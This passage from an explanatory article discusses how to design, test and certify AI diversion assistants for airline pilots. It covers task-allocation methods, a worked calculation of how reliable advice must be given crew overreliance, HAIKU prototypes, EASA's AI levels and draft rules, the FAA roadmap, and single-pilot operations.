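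The third row is the easiest to miss because it has no instrument or checklist. SafeTeam suggests interviews and field visits, but it has the designer start from the new idea and collect information related to it, so a designer who wants to build a better table of airport data will mostly ask pilots about airport data.

### Starting from pilots' stories

*The machine as a partner* describes PRODEC, a method that begins with operators' own accounts of their work. Researchers turn these accounts into timelines of tasks, which form the procedural half of the method. From the timelines they derive the declarative half, a list of the necessary functions and the people or machines that could perform them. Then they build a prototype, have operators use it in a simulator, and compare what the operators did with what the timelines prescribed. They use the differences to revise both halves.

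The researchers used PRODEC to develop a virtual assistant for fighter pilots in the MOHICAN project. From the pilots' stories, they identified three processes that run throughout a mission, such as flying the aircraft, and eight that occur only at times, such as avoiding threats from the ground. They derived 21 functions from these processes. Three pilots then flew five rounds of increasingly difficult simulations, each about an hour long. For some voice functions, the team simulated the assistant's responses so that pilots could try them before the software existed.

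After the first round, the researchers found that pilots needed reminders of the safe altitude and heading. They added this unplanned function to the next version. Pilots trusted the assistant to give these reminders when the mission was easy, but their trust fell sharply when the mission became difficult and took up more of their attention. The latest version therefore also estimates the pilot's workload.

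*The machine as a partner* describes PRODEC as validated in MOHICAN, but the simulations support a narrower claim, that the method can find a function the first task analysis missed. They can't show how much each redesign improved trust or performance, because there were only three pilots and both the assistant and the difficulty changed between rounds.

For the diversion assistant, the useful story is from the pilot who avoided Hanover because he expected heavy traffic there. A designer who hears it will add "consider where the other aircraft will go" to the chart. The designer may still be unable to automate this operation, but will know that the assistant's score does not account for it.

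### Four candidates and their risks

In SafeTeam's second step, the designer copies the chart and changes the colours to show the machine's new share. Every changed operation then goes into a table, along with the operations that depend on it. The discussion questions include what happens to a human decision when a machine takes over the analysis before it, and whether the change removes work that kept the operator informed. Here are four candidates for the diversion assistant.

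| Candidate | What the machine does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | Marks problem values throughout the flight | A badly chosen threshold rules out a good airport |
| Proposal | Names an airport when the emergency starts | The crew checks only the facts in the table |
| Both | Highlights in normal flight, then proposes | The crew's own plan doesn't fit the emergency, so it falls back on the proposal |
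| Automatic turn | Picks an airport and turns unless stopped | A busy crew misses the chance to object |

SafeTeam gives seven principles to guide the allocation. Human and machine should share a goal, make their status and intentions visible, and have a shared understanding of the situation. The human should be able to direct the machine and have neither too much nor too little to do. The other two principles concern trust and ethics. Some principles would be hard to test, such as the one that artificial agents should "understand and accept" ethical standards. Designers can turn others directly into specifications. For instance, if the assistant's intentions have to be visible, it must announce when its ranking changes and which value caused the change.

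In the third step, the designer adds two columns to the table, one for risks and one for ways to reduce them. SafeTeam supplies questions for each phase. For acquisition, the designer asks when the machine might treat outdated information as true. For selection, the questions include how the machine shows its uncertainty and what happens when the human and the machine disagree.

SafeTeam's example is an assistant that predicts whether an approach will become unstable, in which case the crew should break it off and try again. A false alarm causes an unnecessary go-around, which carries its own risks, and a missed warning makes a dangerous approach look safe. The table gives the remedy for both risks as "To be decided". It also lists complacency in the pilot who monitors the instruments, with recurrent training as the remedy. This remedy is weak because training can't remove the limits on sustained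 attention that Bainbridge described. Still, marking the remedy for a serious risk as undecided helps a designer see that the allocation isn't ready. SafeTeam developed the procedure alongside two of its own projects and states that nobody has tested the final version.

The designer could list two remedies for the proposal's main risk, the empty column and the delayed recommendation, both of which pilots suggested after the Hanover scenario. Neither has much evidence yet, so the trial would have to test both.

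### How reliable the advice has to be

A short calculation shows what the trial has to measure. Let *h* be the probability that pilots without advice choose well, *r* the probability that the assistant's advice is right, and *d* the probability that pilots catch wrong advice and choose well anyway. If pilots always follow correct advice, they choose well with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*d*. The advice helps when this is greater than *h*, which means

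$$r > \frac{h-d}{1-d}$$

In the Hanover scenario, seven of the eight baseline pilots avoided the crowded airport, so *h* is 7/8. Two of the eight who received only recommendations avoided it, so *d* is 2/8. The advice would then have to be right more than 83% of the time:

$$\frac{7/8-2/8}{1-2/8} = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

In the combined version, five of eight avoided Hanover, which lowers the threshold to 67%. Pilots who catch more errors can benefit from a less reliable assistant. If a crew never catches an error, *d* is zero and the assistant has to be right more often than the crew.

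These percentages are illustrative, and two of the assumptions behind them matter a great deal. The first is that eight pilots per group give usable probabilities. The second is that unaided pilots do equally well whether or not the assistant would have been right. In practice, the assistant will probably be right mostly in straightforward cases, which pilots also handle well alone. If unaided pilots succeed with probability *a* where the advice is right and *b* where it is wrong, the condition becomes

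$$r > \frac{b-d}{(b-d)+(1-a)}$$

The table shows how far the thresholds move.

| Assumption | Recommendations only | Combined version |
|---|---|---|
| Hanover counts as they stand | 83% | 67% |
| One more baseline pilot chooses Hanover | 67% | 33% |
| No baseline pilot chooses Hanover | 100% | 100% |
| Unaided pilots are right 98% of the time when the advice is right (*a* = 0.98, *b* = 7/8) | 97% | 93% |

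If a single baseline pilot had chosen differently, the first threshold could have been anywhere from 67% to 100%. The 98% in the last row is invented, but the row shows why a respectable average reliability may not be enough. When pilots rarely need help, correct advice adds little, and the occasional wrong recommendation can outweigh that benefit.

The assumption that pilots always follow correct advice also favours the assistant. If they rejected one correct recommendation in eight and then chose badly, even perfect advice would leave them no better off than the baseline pilots. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any time the assistant saves. It also counts every bad choice equally, whether the result is a long wait near Hanover or an aircraft running off a short runway.

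### Running the trial and deciding

The designer takes the test scenarios from the risk table. For the risk "The crew checks only the facts in the table", the scenario is a flight on which something outside that table makes the recommended airport a bad choice. The designer should prepare several such flights with different missing factors, because an assistant improved after Hanover might handle traffic well and still overlook a strike by ground staff. On other flights the advice must be correct, so that the designer can estimate *a* and measure how often crews reject good recommendations.

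The trial would need many more participants than the earlier one. It would take roughly 30 crews per group, or 240 pilots across four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong choices from six in eight to three in eight. Giving each crew several wrong recommendations would save money, but only the first would cleanly measure overreliance, because crews are more wary after it.

Even a trial of that size would miss habits that take months to form. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from EUROCONTROL, proposes simulations that last months instead of days. It also raises the question of how to certify a safety-critical system if complacency is likely and the AI can fail, and no method described so far answers it.

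Suppose the trial reproduces the Hanover counts, unaided pilots are right 98% of the time in the easy cases, and the engineers estimate that the advice is right 90% of the time. The proposal then fails both alone, where the threshold is 97%, and combined with highlighting, where it is 93%. The designer should release the highlighting alone, provided that it passed its own test, and keep working on the proposal. The automatic turn would already have been ruled out, because a diversion usually leaves the crew time to give consent. If the advice later reached 95%, only the combined version would pass.

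### A checklist of 165 requirements

A trial tests only the risks that somebody thought of. *Human Factors Requirements* offers a broader list, with 165 requirements in eight areas. Its author compiled it for HAIKU, a European project on AI assistants in aviation, and 51 of the requirements also appear in guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency.

| Area | Requirements | What it covers |
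|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Involving users at every stage |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | Division of tasks, oversight, final authority |
| Sense-making | 44 | Shared awareness, explanations, emergencies |
| Communication | 21 | Dialogue, speech and gestures |
| Teamworking | 11 | How human and machine work together |
| Errors and failure management | 13 | Detecting AI errors and recovering from them |
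| Competencies and training | 18 | New skills and how to teach them |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | Staffing, acceptance, ethics and wellbeing |

(The paper's subtotals, which this table combines, add up to 167.)

The last two areas go well beyond cockpit design and include a legal concern. A pilot in the earlier interviews expected a certified system's recommendation to protect him in court, but *Human Factors Requirements* warns that a court may instead ask why he didn't recognise bad advice. A better display can't remove this legal risk, which will affect whether pilots use the assistant and how willingly they overrule it.

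HAIKU's design teams applied the list to three prototypes, usually spending a full day on each. One of them, COMBI, is a diversion assistant trained on data that suggests up to three airports in less than a minute. When both the destination and the planned alternate are unavailable, a crew can take 12 to 15 minutes to find a suitable airport. Pilots can choose one of COMBI's suggestions, question the selection or find their own solution. As with the Hanover assistant, checking the suggestions could take up much of the time saved.

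The second prototype, FOCUS, helps a pilot who is flying alone and has just had a shock, such as a lightning strike. Such a shock typically disrupts thinking for about 20 seconds. FOCUS detects it from signals such as breathing and heart rate, tracks where the pilot is looking, and highlights the instrument that needs attention. The third, ISA, suggests the order in which aircraft should use a runway.

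The clearest results come from FOCUS, where the review raised 27 issues. The team refined how the display shows whether the assistant is on, considered spoken guidance, added workload measures, and examined whether the highlights could interfere with other alarms. It also planned a systematic search for ways the system could fail. For COMBI, the paper says only that the questions about roles and sense-making helped the team refine the concept. All the teams found the reviews useful, but nobody compared a reviewed design with an unreviewed one. The list therefore seems good at revealing questions a team has overlooked, but it is unknown whether pilots perform better as a result.

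### EASA's levels of AI

A regulator has to approve the assistant before an airline can use it. EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how they share work and authority with people. This table applies those levels to a diversion.

| Level | Facts and analysis | Choice of airport | Flying there | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Machine helps | Crew | Crew | Crew |
| 1B | Machine helps | Machine advises, crew chooses | Crew | Crew |
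| 2A | Machine helps | Machine decides within a task the crew has given it | Machine, which reports back | Crew directs and can overrule |
| 2B | Both share a picture of the situation | Both work out a solution | Either, and they can swap tasks | Partly shared, under human oversight |
| 3A | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine, but a human can intervene |
| 3B | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine alone |

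A 2026 EASA paper also includes a level 0 for AI that collects and analyses information without any direct contact with the user or link to a decision.

The biggest change comes between 2A and 2B. At 2A, the machine works towards the crew's goal under a fixed division of tasks. At 2B, it can take the initiative, negotiate and change the division during the flight. According to *Human Factors Requirements*, no AI system in civil aviation does this yet. DIRC, which shares air traffic dynamically with a human controller, shows what this might demand of people.

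The levels are harder to apply than the table suggests. *Human Factors Requirements* puts COMBI at 2A/2B because pilots can negotiate with it, but COMBI only suggests airports, so its authority would fit 1B. The paper puts ISA at 2A, although ISA changes the runway sequence by itself if the controller does nothing for a short time. On the older ten-level scale, COMBI is at level 3 and ISA is at level 6, and only the latter lets the system act without a human response. Reporting only the EASA level would hide that difference, so a designer should also state what happens if the crew doesn't respond.

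### The proposed European rules and the FAA's approach

In November 2025, EASA turned part of this guidance into draft rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The notice contains what EASA calls detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the notice's scope as levels 1 and 2, with guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Assurance here means evidence that the system does what its developers intended.

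The draft covers data-driven AI, meaning systems that learn from examples, so it would apply to COMBI but probably not to the hand-tuned score behind the Hanover recommendation. Pilots would find it hard to tell the two apart, and both can omit the same factor. General cockpit rules still apply to the score. One of them, EASA's standard CS 25.1302, requires controls and displays to suit their users in normal flight and in emergencies. But overreliance doesn't depend on how developers built the system, so there is little reason to test for it in only one of them.

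The rules were not yet final in late 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had still not responded to them in September. EASA had also planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

EASA's technical guidance is moving towards goal-driven agents faster than the rules are. The draft EASA released in June 2026 extends the guidance to level 3. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts. According to EASA, level 3 could lead to operations in which the human is "either remotely present, or not present".

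At a conference in September, EASA showed ten AI systems it had selected from 50 submissions. One of them, Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. AVweb quotes the company as saying that "the pilot remains the decision-maker", which would put the system at level 1B. The diversion experiments suggest that designers most need trials in which the system gives wrong advice at this level, because the system can still influence the choice even though the pilot formally has full authority.

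The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance builds on existing certification practice and proceeds in small steps, starting with lower-risk uses. It separates AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service, whereas EASA's levels separate systems by their relationship with the user. The designer of the diversion assistant needs the FAA's distinction to judge whether earlier test results still apply to the software on board, and EASA's to decide what the crew should have to do in the tests.

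*Human Factors Requirements* notes that the FAA's roadmap has so far focused more on safety than on human factors and opposes describing AI as if it were a person. The FAA's William Kaliardos argued in 2023 that such systems are essentially more automation. The objection matters in practice because a crew that thinks of the assistant as a colleague may hand over responsibility that software can't bear. In one study the paper cites, teams performed better when they knew their partner was an AI. But treating a system as ordinary automation doesn't make its behaviour easier to predict, and a regulator still has to test how crews respond when a learned system behaves unexpectedly.

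### One pilot at the controls

A designer can use the same task chart to examine a smaller crew. In SafeTeam's approach example, in one row a pilot announces the plan to the other, and several rows depend on the second pilot monitoring speed and track. If the design removes the second pilot, the designer has to reassign each of these operations to another person or system. The announcement has no obvious replacement, because saying a plan aloud to a colleague also lets the colleague check it.

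EASA commissioned a study of extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other rests. The researchers assessed the hazards and compared the arrangement with today's two-pilot cockpit. They concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpit designs, it was not possible to show sufficiently that one pilot at the controls would be as safe as two. Their concerns included the lone pilot becoming ill or drowsy, the resting pilot being groggy after waking, and the loss of cross-checking.

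Airbus and Dassault had both worked on the concept. Pilot unions, which had campaigned for two pilots at the controls at all times, welcomed the conclusion. Because the finding concerns missing evidence, it leaves open whether a new cockpit could meet the standard. It puts the burden of proof on the developers, which seems right when the second pilot is an existing safeguard with a long record.

A technical system may replace only part of a second pilot's role. In two rounds of simulation, FOCUS helped startled pilots quickly regain awareness and control, as a second pilot would after a lightning strike. But it relies on standard procedures for known emergencies and offers no second opinion on where to land.
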